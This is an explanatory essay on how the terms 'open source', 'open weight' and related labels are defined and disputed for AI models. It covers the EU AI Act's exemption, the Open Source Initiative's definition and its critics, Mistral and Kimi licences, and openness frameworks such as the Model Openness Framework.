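# Disputed terms in AI: open source, agent and reasoning, and whether official definitions help

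## Kinds of definition and the parts of an AI system

Companies, researchers, campaigners and regulators use the terms "open source", "agent" and "reasoning" in conflicting ways when they discuss artificial intelligence (AI). In software, "open source" describes programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In AI, people apply it to anything from a complete release of data, code and model to a single file that comes with conditions. "Agent" suggests software that pursues a goal with some independence, but sellers use the word for scripted chatbots as well as for systems that work unattended for hours. "Reasoning" is a human activity, but since about 2024 people have also used the word for a class of models that write intermediate text before they answer. Some organisations that claim authority over these words, such as legislatures, regulators and standards bodies, have tried to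 settle their meanings with official definitions. People disagree about whether that helps the public.

In European law, the label "open source" can exempt a company from several duties. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the supplier of a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model and, if it has no base in the EU, appoint a representative there. These duties don't apply if the supplier releases the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. The supplier must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive, has been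 able to fine suppliers who break the rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Mistral Large 4 is a model with about a trillion parameters from the French company Mistral. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) appeared on 6 October 2026, when customers could reach the model only through a preview service on Mistral's own terms. Mistral itself described the model as "open weight", and the downloadable files followed on 29 October. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the licence lets almost anyone use, change and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on interpreting the Act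 list a requirement to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a licence, so Large 4 probably falls outside the exemption. A less restrictive licence might not have helped, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk above a certain amount of training computation, which a model of this size may well have passed.

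The label matters to buyers too. In December 2025 Mistral released two coding models on the same day, Devstral Small 2 and the larger Devstral 2, which it advertised as an "open model". Willison (2026), a programmer, pointed out that the smaller model had a standard Apache 2.0 licence, while the larger one's licence gave no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

### What an AI system is made of

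Most disputes over these terms arise because people have different parts of an AI system in mind. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are not yet useful. Developers adjust them by running a program, the training code, on text, images and other material, the training data. First a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as words or fragments of words. The training code then gives the model a sequence of tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process, often for trillions of tokens.

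The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six training stages for one model. They begin with pre-training on bulk text, continue with fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and end with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The developers published the model's weights from each stage, the training code and the data mixtures.

Weights do nothing until other software, called inference code, loads them and does the arithmetic. The inference code turns a user's text into tokens, uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the *Kimi-K3* page gives a one-line command that starts an inference program. But the weights contain 2.8 trillion parameters and take up 1.56 terabytes.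 Mistral's Large 4 is smaller but still needs eight high-end Nvidia chips in its standard version, so most users will pay someone else to run it. Providers usually charge by the token, and KIberblick gives Mistral's price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

A tool call is model output that names an action, such as searching the web or running a program, for the surrounding software to carry out. The software then adds the result to the model's input as more tokens. Moonshot advertised that an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, could spread one task over up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. Tool calls matter a lot for the word "agent", and they are one reason to distinguish a "model" from a "system". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* notes that the Act treats a model as a building block, which becomes an AI system only when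 someone combines it with other components.

Developers can release some of these parts and keep others. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss release that includes weights, training code, tokenizer, evaluation code and a list of every training dataset, all open for download. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Mistral Large 3*, an older Mistral model, records downloadable weights but no information on the pretraining data. Both releases license their weights under Apache 2.0, so readers cannot tell from the licence name which parts were released.

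### What definitions are for

People define words for several purposes. Hitchcock's book on definition mentions explaining a term, making a vague one precise, stipulating a usage and advocating a position. *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) sorts definitions into seven kinds. Five uses matter for AI terms, and much confusion comes from mistaking one kind of definition for another.

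A dictionary entry reports usage, so it can be right or wrong. A lexicographer who studied the trade press of October 2026 would have to count Deutscher's headline as evidence, and might write an entry like "open source, *of an AI model*: having weights that the public can download, or will soon be able to". A software lawyer could dislike that entry but be unable to show that it is false. The dictionary would also list other senses, since most common words have several related ones, which linguists call polysemy. "School" can mean a building, an institution or the people in it, and context nearly always makes clear which. In AI, "model" may mean a file of weights, a commercial service or a whole family of versions. Context does not always settle the meaning, though. The Kimi K3 licence covers "model weights, parameters", and a later clause refers to customers who control "inputs, parameters,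 or training data", where "parameters" could mean the weights again or the settings a customer sends with a request. This ambiguity is not dishonest. It differs from strategic polysemy, in which a speaker deliberately exploits a word's several senses.

In a stipulation, an author announces what a word will mean in the rest of a text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does so in small print: "Here, 'open' means downloadable weights unless stated otherwise." A stipulation cannot be false, but it can mislead a reader who skips it. Someone who read only the title would probably not guess that, in Mozilla's own analysis, none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for. The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software. Contracts also stipulate meanings, and the new wording can be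 as vague as the term it defines. The licences for Kimi K3 and Mistral's Large 4 both define "Model as a Service" as access that gives a third party "meaningful control" over inputs, parameters or training data. As KIberblick observed of Mistral's version, the licence does not settle when a customer who can type more or less anything into a product has that control.

Operational definitions specify what to measure. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", the European Commission checks whether its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, single calculations on decimal numbers) and whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically reaches that figure. The threshold is easy to apply once the amount of computation is known, but that amount is only a proxy for breadth, the quality the regulator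 cares about. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed 10²³ FLOP and not count as general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can count if it is versatile enough. The Commission therefore calls the test indicative.

Legal definitions, such as that of "free and open-source licence" in the Act, bind people even if they use the terms differently. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the phrase but are not law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading. Legal and professional senses of the same phrase can differ. The Commission accepts licences with proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that endanger public safety, whereas the OSI's software definition, as Mozilla summarises it, forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that barred work on weapons, for example, might meet the Commission's criteria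 but not the OSI's.

Persuasive definitions, which the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described and named in 1938, aim to change attitudes. The speaker takes a word that people admire, keeps the admiration and changes what the word applies to. In Stevenson's example, someone in a circle that prizes "culture", meaning wide reading and good taste, insists that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping the group will come to admire that quality too. The phrase "sovereign AI" lends itself to persuasive definition. Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory. Mistral, announcing the weights of Large 4, wrote that it was "defining the sovereign AI category" and connected the phrase with European infrastructure and with customers' power to own and control their models. Those may be good things to have, but the word gives them political weight before any argument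 is made that they amount to sovereignty. Words like "true" and "real" are a common but unreliable sign of persuasive definition. The Commission's FAQ uses the phrase "truly free and open-source license" and then specifies what the licence must allow, so a reader can check what "truly" means there.

Official definitions often mix these purposes. They usually start from existing usage and make it more precise, which philosophers call explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "planet", whose new definition was far clearer and kept much of the old usage, including eight of the planets, but excluded Pluto. Making a term more precise requires deciding which cases to exclude, and in AI some of those cases involve companies with a financial stake in the decision.

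### Verbal disputes

Some arguments about Large 4 may be about the meanings of words rather than about Large 4. In 1907 the American philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Nobody in the story disputes where the man or the squirrel was at any moment, only whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on the meaning of "go round". The man does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it.

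In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers generalizes from this case. Roughly, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the parties as well as on the sentence they dispute. Two people who agree about every movement have a verbal dispute about going round the squirrel, but they would have a factual one if they disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse.

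Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed word, along with any terms both sides accept as synonyms, and try to state some part of their disagreement in the words that remain. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself about words, the original dispute had substance and they can continue with that part of it. If they cannot, the dispute was probably verbal. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using that word, about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. In the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything left to disagree about once "planet" is barred.

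Suppose one engineer says Large 4 is open source and another denies it. If they stop using the phrase, they may agree on everything, including that people can download the weights and that hosting companies need Mistral's permission. In that case, the dispute was verbal. But they may still disagree about what auditors can do. One may think a hospital could check the model for bias with the weights alone, while the other thinks it would need to see the training data. An experiment could provide evidence about that. Chalmers also suggests splitting the term, so that "open source 1" means downloadable weights and "open source 2" means weights, code and data information under an unrestricted licence. The engineers can then ask what each kind is useful for.

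A remaining disagreement does not count, even if it is real, when it affects the original one only by settling how to use the phrase. For example, the engineers might still disagree about whether the OSI has the right to decide what "open source" means. Chalmers gives a similar example about Pluto, in which the two sides disagree over who is president of the astronomical society but accept that the president has the last word on terms. Many arguments over official definitions are of this type.

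The test can fail, and Chalmers calls it a heuristic rather than a mechanical procedure. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people barred from using it could not state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. Cohnitz notes that philosophers also contest the common belief that verbal disputes are easy to settle once someone has spotted them.

A verbal dispute can also matter a great deal. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, and words such as "torture" that change how people judge an act. Mistral and a regulator could agree on every line of the Large 4 licence and still argue over whether it is "free and open-source" in the Act's sense. Documentation duties and possible fines would depend on the answer. Distinguishing two senses would not end that argument, because the Act's exemption applies to only one of them.

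### Three questions for any definition

A definition that only its authors know does little to prevent disputes like the one about the squirrel, so it matters which people share it. Lawyers in Brussels may share a sense of "free and open-source" that has never reached people who read headlines. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, while Mozilla's stipulation and much press coverage treat them as the same.

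Definitions differ in how easily outsiders can check whether a system meets them. Anyone can read a licence and download a file. But outsiders cannot confirm from the weights and licence what data Mistral's Large 3 was trained on, whereas Apertus publishes its list of datasets. Numerical thresholds are harder to check than they look, because the developer usually holds the figures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), suppliers may estimate their own training computation if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and they document their assumptions.

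Definitions can become outdated. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission must adjust that figure when technological change makes it necessary. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) faces the same problem with its Open Source AI Definition, which is written in words rather than numbers. It issued version 1.0 in October 2024, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced the first of a series of meetings on what should become of the definition.

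## What the Open Source AI Definition requires and why it is disputed

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) based its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on ideas from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which a processor carries out. Someone who has only the machine code can run the program but will struggle to understand or change it. The Free Software Foundation, a campaigning non-profit, therefore drew up four freedoms for users, which Belshaw quotes in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* They are the freedoms to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies.

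A supplier might still hand over source code that it had deliberately made unreadable. The 1991 version of the Foundation's main licence, the GNU General Public License, dealt with this by defining source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". If the developers edit a tidy, commented file, recipients must get that file.

The phrase passed from there into the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system. Bruce Perens drafted the guidelines, and Debian's developers refined them by email in June 1997, according to a note in O'Reilly's *The Open Source Definition, Version 1.0* (1999). In February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release its browser's source code, people at a strategy meeting in Palo Alto came up with the label "open source". The older term, "free software", had misled newcomers who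 thought "free" referred to price. Perens removed the references to Debian, and the guidelines became the Open Source Definition, which OSI has maintained since.

*The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) lists ten criteria for the terms on which a program is distributed. Two matter most for AI. Clause 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program, and excludes obfuscated code and intermediate forms such as a translator's output. Clause 6 bars any restriction on fields of use, so a licence cannot forbid using a program in business or genetic research. OSI has hardly changed the wording. The tenth item was only a list of example licences in 1998, and it now requires that licences not depend on any particular technology.

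### The preferred form of a trained model

In ordinary software, the author writes source code, readers study it, and a compiler rebuilds the program from it. A trained model has no single component that serves all three purposes.

Weights resemble machine code in that a reader learns little from looking at them and they are the output of a process run on other materials, so under clause 2 they would seem not to count as source. But programmers almost never edit machine code by hand, whereas developers modify weights all the time. In fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on a fairly small set of new examples, without needing the original data. A firm that wanted a model to draft Danish contracts would start from the weights, but one that wanted to remove all copyrighted novels from a model's training, or to find out why the model gives poor advice about one group of patients,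 would want the data. So the preferred form depends on the intended modification.

Cost also complicates the comparison. Many programmers can compile a program on a laptop. But in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, published just before OSI finished its definition, the industry analyst O'Grady estimated that even if a developer released all of a large model's training data, at most two or three organisations could use it to build a replacement.

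### How OSI drafted the definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started work on the problem in 2022 and first proposed to finish in 2025, which the organisations it consulted thought was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic phrase, and that European regulators would define it without them. According to OSI's final report on the process, its board then set a deadline of October 2024. The board also required that developers, users and people affected by AI support the text, and that OSI be able to name existing systems that met it.

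In early 2024 four groups of volunteers each examined one system that its makers described as open: Meta's Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision project OpenCV. The members voted on which components a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. They rated training code, inference code, architecture and parameters as required, but training datasets only as "maybe required". The organisers set the cutoff above that category, arbitrarily by their own account, and tested what would happen if datasets were optional. They hoped that Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, would qualify, while Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, would not.

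So OSI chose its criterion partly by looking at which models would qualify. People usually start from clear cases when they make a term more precise, but this means that Pythia's success in the later tests is no evidence that the criterion was right. Some participants objected to the voting and called the choice of volunteers biased. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta.

### What version 1.0 demands

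Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone may use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and may study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters, the code and what the definition calls "data information".

The developer must release the parameters, meaning the weights and any other configuration settings, under "OSI-approved terms". OSI avoided the word "licence" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to license, and a clear statement that the weights are free for everyone could be enough.

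The code requirement covers the complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that filtered the data, the training settings, the tokenizer and the inference code, all under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The 1998 definition did not require programmers to publish their compilers. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the two definitions differ because training code is not standardised, whereas compilers are, so a programmer can get by with someone else's.

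Data information must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include a complete description of all the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and processed it. The developer must also list the training data that is available publicly or from third parties, including for a fee, and state where to get it. A developer who named the web crawls and published the filtering code would have a good chance of meeting this requirement, while one who wrote only "we used high-quality web text" would fail.

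The definition requires every component, whatever the developer calls the release, so a company cannot publish only a weights file and describe it as "open source weights".

The "skilled person" test is the least settled part of the text. An earlier draft from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), version 0.0.8, referred to someone who could "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final version replaces "recreate" with "build" and does not specify which data the person would use. In a thread about draft 0.0.9 on OSI's forum, a contributor who had translated every draft into Japanese noted that "skilled person" suggests patent law, where it means an imaginary person of ordinary skill in a field. The contributor chose a plainer Japanese phrase to avoid arguments about what ordinary skill is. OSI defines a skilled person as anyone with the current knowledge, experience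 and competence to perform a task.

The phrase "substantially equivalent" is also unclear. It cannot mean an exact copy, because two training runs on identical data can produce models that answer some questions differently. It might mean similar scores on standard tests, or similar weaknesses, and an auditor would care much more about the weaknesses. The test also seems to be about whether the information is sufficient, not whether the person has the money to use it, since a skilled person without a large budget could not build most current models however detailed the description. Nobody can settle a doubtful case cheaply, because the obvious way to check is to train the model again.

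OSI sorts training data into four classes according to what the law allows.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do, according to OSI's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available, such as web pages | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
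| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for reasons it can explain, such as personal records | Describe it in detail |

The first row goes further than the definition. Version 1.0 requires a list of publicly available data, but no clause requires developers to share data they could lawfully release. Suppose a company pays its own staff to write a million example dialogues and keeps them private for commercial reasons. According to the FAQ, the preferred form includes all legally shareable training data, so the company would have to publish the dialogues, but a thorough description appears to be enough under the definition alone. OSI officials have usually paraphrased the stricter version, and some of the dispute over training data comes from people reading different documents.

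### Hard cases

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on thirteen systems in 2024. The systems that passed were Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute AI2, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. OSI concluded that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass if their makers changed the licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's older model Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

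These results are weaker than they look, because most of the reviewers could not find the documents they needed to finish, and LLM360 certified itself. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has also given conflicting accounts of Falcon. During the drafting, it wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence, because its makers did not share data information. The final report gives the licence as the only problem. OSI says that the lists are not certifications and that it will keep reviewing legal terms, as it does for software, rather than individual systems. Buyers therefore have no official body to ask whether a particular model meets the definition.

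Pythia shows why OSI did not insist on published datasets. Its developers trained it on the Pile, a large open text collection that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. OSI thought sharing the Pile was probably legal in Japan but was unsure about the European Union. If the definition required published datasets, Pythia might be open source in Japan but not in the United States. A court decision might also end its open source status years after release, along with the status of everything built on it. Under the data information requirement, a developer can replace the missing parts with similar text, and Pythia's status doesn't change.

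Medical records are a harder case because patients may agree to let researchers use their records to develop AI, but not to publish them. A hospital that trains a model on such records to spot early signs of sepsis can still meet the definition if it releases the weights and all its code on approved terms and describes the records closely, including which wards they came from, what period they cover, who labelled them and by what rules. OSI's idea is that a second hospital could then build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

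This would help the second hospital considerably, since it could run the first model, adapt it, or repeat the whole procedure. But its patients might be older or sicker, and a model trained on them might behave differently, which makes "substantially equivalent" hard to judge. It also could not check whether the first hospital's staff had mislabelled a tenth of the cases, because a description contains only what its writers know. The definition also does not address the problem that models can reproduce parts of their training data, which a reader pointed out in the comments under a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. A hospital with good reason to withhold its records may therefore have some reason to withhold the weights too.

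OSI applied similar reasoning to a model trained on posts licensed directly from Reddit, a discussion site. It would count as open source if the developer gave enough detail for others to build an equivalent model from the Reddit pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In federated learning, many institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, so there is no combined dataset to publish. Requiring developers to publish one would exclude all such models, even if the developers were open about everything else.

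BLOOM failed because its licence restricts what people may use the model for, although its makers supplied enough components to satisfy the reviewers. OSAID, like the 1998 definition, allows no restrictions on use, so even a ban on uses that nearly everyone condemns would disqualify a fully documented model. OSI holds that responsible use is a separate matter, which governments can regulate, and that nothing in the definition stops developers from acting responsibly. A practical drawback is that BLOOM and Mixtral both fail, and the label does not show why, even though an auditor could learn far more from BLOOM.

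### Whether training data is the source code

Many critics think the data requirement is much too weak. Carter called the definition "incredibly lax" in *Concerns regarding the “Open Source AI Definition” 1.0-RC2* (2024), a post on a Debian mailing list. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier (2024) argued that a neural network gets its behaviour from its training data, so the data is the source code, and a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. Kühn (2024) wrote *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. His main complaint is that the public cannot reproduce the process that made the model.

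One of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) replies, in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, is that data doesn't program a model in the way that source code programs the Linux kernel. It argues that people write the kernel's source code line by line and can reliably rebuild the same machine code from it, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. This doesn't answer Schneier very well, because training data may still be what a developer would want to change, even if each training run produces a slightly different model. OSI's FAQ also concedes that training data is important for studying a model, and the freedom to study is one of the four that the definition promises.

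OSI's case is stronger on modification, since practitioners do adapt models without the original data, and the volunteers who voted in 2024 ranked training code above datasets. Its legal argument is better still, because it holds even if data is as important as the critics believe. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them. Copyright also differs between countries, and any very large collection will contain some protected material by accident. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) sets out these difficulties along with the medical one. OSI argues that requiring fully published data for the label would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while its closed competitors trained on everything.

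Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, replied in the comments under Schneier's post. He denied that the definition allows secret training data and wrote that a developer must release all the data it can legally share, which is the FAQ's stricter rule. He also asked whether people wanted open source AI trained on medical data, and invited those who did to help improve the text.

Schneier had already accepted that OSI had a point about medicine and federated learning. He suggested calling such models "open weights". But that label would group a hospital that published all its code and a full description of its records with a company that published a single file.

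If both sides stopped saying "source code", as Chalmers's method recommends, much of their disagreement would remain. They would still differ over how much an outsider can find out from a description of the data. A trial could help with that question by giving one team the data and another only the data information, then comparing the faults each finds in the model. But both sides could agree on the result and still argue about which projects deserve an admired name. The niche argument is part of that second dispute, and it has weakened since 2024. The developers of OLMo and Apertus train on open datasets, and EleutherAI has released an openly licensed collection called the Common Pile. A strict rule would exclude many models today, but some would still qualify.

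Kühn is less certain about the right answer than his title suggests. He regards public, freely licensed training data as the ideal, but thinks some compromise might be acceptable and expects the question to take at least a decade to settle. He objects to OSI adopting a definition so soon. The 1998 definition drew on many years of experience with free software, and Debian, an independent project, had written most of it. For the AI definition, OSI had only a few language models to examine and felt it needed a definition that some of them already met. Kühn wanted OSI to reissue the text as "recommendations" and announced that he would run for its board to make that happen.

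The organisations OSI consulted in 2023 had warned that regulators would not wait a decade for a definition. OSI moved quickly, but the European Commission still wrote its own criteria for a free and open-source licence, as those organisations had feared.

### Whether AI needs a definition of its own

Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK and a former OSI board member, thinks OSI should not have written a separate definition for AI. Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, agrees. Neither had changed their mind when FOSS Force, an online publication about free software, interviewed them about a year after the launch. Brock would define openness only for components such as software, data and weights, because each has its own legal rules, and would add a new definition only where one is missing. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

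Perens believes the 1998 definition applies easily to AI without changes. He also objects on privacy grounds that if an AI remembers a conversation, the user becomes a contributor, and most users would not want their contributions to be public. This seems mistaken for most products, which store conversations separately from the weights. Similarly, an open source email program does not oblige anyone to publish their email. His objection would be reasonable if a company trained a later version of the model on its users' conversations, and the data would then probably fall into OSI's unshareable class.

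Before the launch, O'Grady went further than either of them and argued that the term "open source" cannot and should not extend to AI. He wanted a new name, like the separate label "Fair Source" that emerged after some companies asked for commercial protections in open source licences. He thought OSI's position on data might be correct but takes much longer to explain than its critics' case, which fits in a headline. He feared that distrust of the AI definition would spread to the software one.

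OSI answers that clause 2 cannot be applied to models until someone decides what the preferred form of a model is. Perens can easily apply the old definition only if he has already decided this. The proposed new name would avoid this problem, but by 2024 companies were already advertising "open source" models and the EU's AI Act already contained an exemption for them. If OSI had declined to define the phrase, courts and regulators would still have had to define it.

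Brock also blames OSI for a later report, sponsored by Meta, whose writers made up their own definitions of open source AI and open source software. She thought this would not have happened if OSI had left the subject alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejects the charge, arguing that Meta was misusing the term before OSAID existed. That is a fair defence against Brock, but it doesn't answer Perens's complaint. OSI hoped a definition would reduce openwashing, the practice of calling restricted releases open, but a year later it was still reporting openwashing as a problem.

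### Meta's objection and the record of adoption

Meta rejected the definition as soon as OSI published it. A spokesperson quoted in Axios's *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) said that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that earlier definitions did not cover the complexity of modern models. The second claim is true, and OSI gave it as the reason for writing a new definition. But it does not explain the disagreement over Llama, because Meta's licence restricts who may use the model and for what, and the 1998 definition also rules out such restrictions.

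Meta's statement reflects a more serious worry that the standard is too strict for any commercially important model to meet. OSI insists that AI systems must meet a minimum standard but may otherwise differ, just as Linux and BSD, another family of operating systems, are both open source despite having very different licences.

Few models meet the OSAID. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, O'Grady (2026) surveyed 68 leading models in the spring of 2026, 28 of them closed, and found that none of the other 40 counted as open source AI under a scheme the G7 governments had just proposed. Like the OSAID, that scheme requires full training code but not training data. IBM published its methods without the code, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released only some of its training code. OLMo and Pythia would have qualified, but O'Grady left them out because they could not compete with the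 models on his list.

OSI softened the data requirement so that open source AI would not be confined to a niche, and lost the support of people like Kühn. But developers of leading models were also withholding their training code, so their models still did not qualify. OSI has had some success with licences. According to its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), five of the ten most used open models have OSI-approved licences, though this does not mean they meet OSAID.

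### Who approves the terms

In *Open Source When We Say So*, Kyle Mitchell (2024), a lawyer who writes about software licences, pointed out that the Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release each component under "OSI-approved" terms or licences. The 1998 definition does not mention OSI. Under it, a program with a generous enough licence was open source whether or not OSI had looked at the licence, and OSI sometimes refused to approve good licences because they duplicated existing ones.

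In Mitchell's example, a developer publishes all the data, code and weights under a newly written licence that lets anyone do anything. That release does not meet OSAID until OSI approves the licence. He suspected the phrase requiring approval had slipped in by accident. But the FAQ's one-sentence definition of open source AI also includes approval by OSI, so the requirement looks more like a policy.

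The policy has some merit, because anyone can look up a licence on a list, whereas checking an unfamiliar one against ten criteria takes a lawyer. OSI's discretion is also limited, since it says it will approve terms for parameters only if they secure all four freedoms. But the policy causes delay. In the summer of 2026, OSI encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models, for review. During such a review, a model under the new licence is in the position Mitchell described, however much its makers have published.

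### The position in late 2026

OSI planned from the start to revise the definition. Its 2024 report promised that a committee would suggest changes every quarter, and at a conference in October 2025 OSI staff gave an update on the recommendations to the board for a new version. By then Kühn had already argued that revision would be difficult because, once companies rely on version 1.0, OSI will find it very hard to announce that a system is no longer open source. Loosening the rules would avoid this problem, since systems that already qualify would still do so.

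Duane O'Brien, the new executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), told members in *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that OSI still needs to find out whether the licences and procedures it has used for software will work for models, and warned that the process would be messy.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and Duke University held the first Open Source AI Salon in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026, the day after the All Things Open conference, where OSI had launched the definition two years earlier. Invited experts met for a day of discussion, and OSI scheduled another salon in Barcelona for 27 October. OSI asked participants for their views on the definition's future and how to apply it in practice, and said it would use them to set its research and policy priorities. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat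 what they heard but not who said it. When OSI published its account of the salons on 10 November, its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

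## Open weights, partial openness and the rewards for the "open source" label

Some of the biggest companies that give models away now advertise them as "open weight" instead of "open source". Amazon (2026) introduced its downloadable model Ergo on 1 December 2026 as "a fully open-weights model". In October, Mistral announced in a headline that Large 4 was "now open weight".

A release has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever else the developer withholds or restricts. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) accepts that this is very useful to users, who can run the model on their own machines and pay only for hardware and electricity, choose which company hosts it, or fine-tune it on data they would rather not send to anyone. But they cannot find out much about why the model gives a particular answer. As an example of what fuller openness allows, OSI cites a study of AI2's model Olmo,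 in which researchers added new information to the training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at different points in training, both of which AI2 had published.

The term "open-weight" leaves the licence vague. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, count a model as open-weight if people can download its parameters and freely modify and fine-tune them. Gabriel Toscano, in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), a talk on research mentored by OSI, requires only that the parameters be accessible, so a model licensed only for academic research would still qualify. Amazon and Mistral both use "fully open-weight", which means no more than "open-weight" because people can either download the weights or not. A hurried reader could mistake it for "fully open".

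### Thresholds, tiers and lists of parts

OSI treats "open source" as a threshold that a system either meets or misses. The best argument for this is that the freedoms depend on one another. If a licence bans commercial use, published training code is no use to a company, but a scheme that adds up points could still score the release highly. The disadvantage is that very different releases can get the same verdict, as with BLOOM and Mixtral.

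In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Basdevant, François and colleagues surveyed the alternatives. Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale has six levels of access, ranging from fully closed models, through models people can use only online, to downloadable and fully open ones. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks 100 indicators. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, objected that such scores can turn transparency into a goal in itself, when its purpose is to make developers accountable.

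The Model Openness Framework, by White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), has three tiers:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents ("cards") describing the model and the data |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, inference and evaluation, the evaluation data, and supporting tools |
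| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved during training |

People often cite the Model Openness Framework as a graded alternative to OSI's threshold, but White and colleagues say it does not measure degrees of openness. They use "openness" only for licensing and "completeness" for how many parts of a model the developer releases. The framework grades completeness in tiers but treats openness as pass-or-fail, so a model gets no class if its developer adds a restriction to a standard open licence, however much else is available. Solaiman's scale counts BLOOM as open, for example, whereas White and colleagues call it "source-available" because its licence restricts use.

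The framework's licensing rule is looser for training data. Class I requires the datasets, but the developer may supply them under any licence or none, which makes sense because developers rarely own the text they train on. Because Class I requires the datasets themselves, the hospital that described its patient records closely but could not publish them would fully meet OSI's definition, yet could not rise above Class II.

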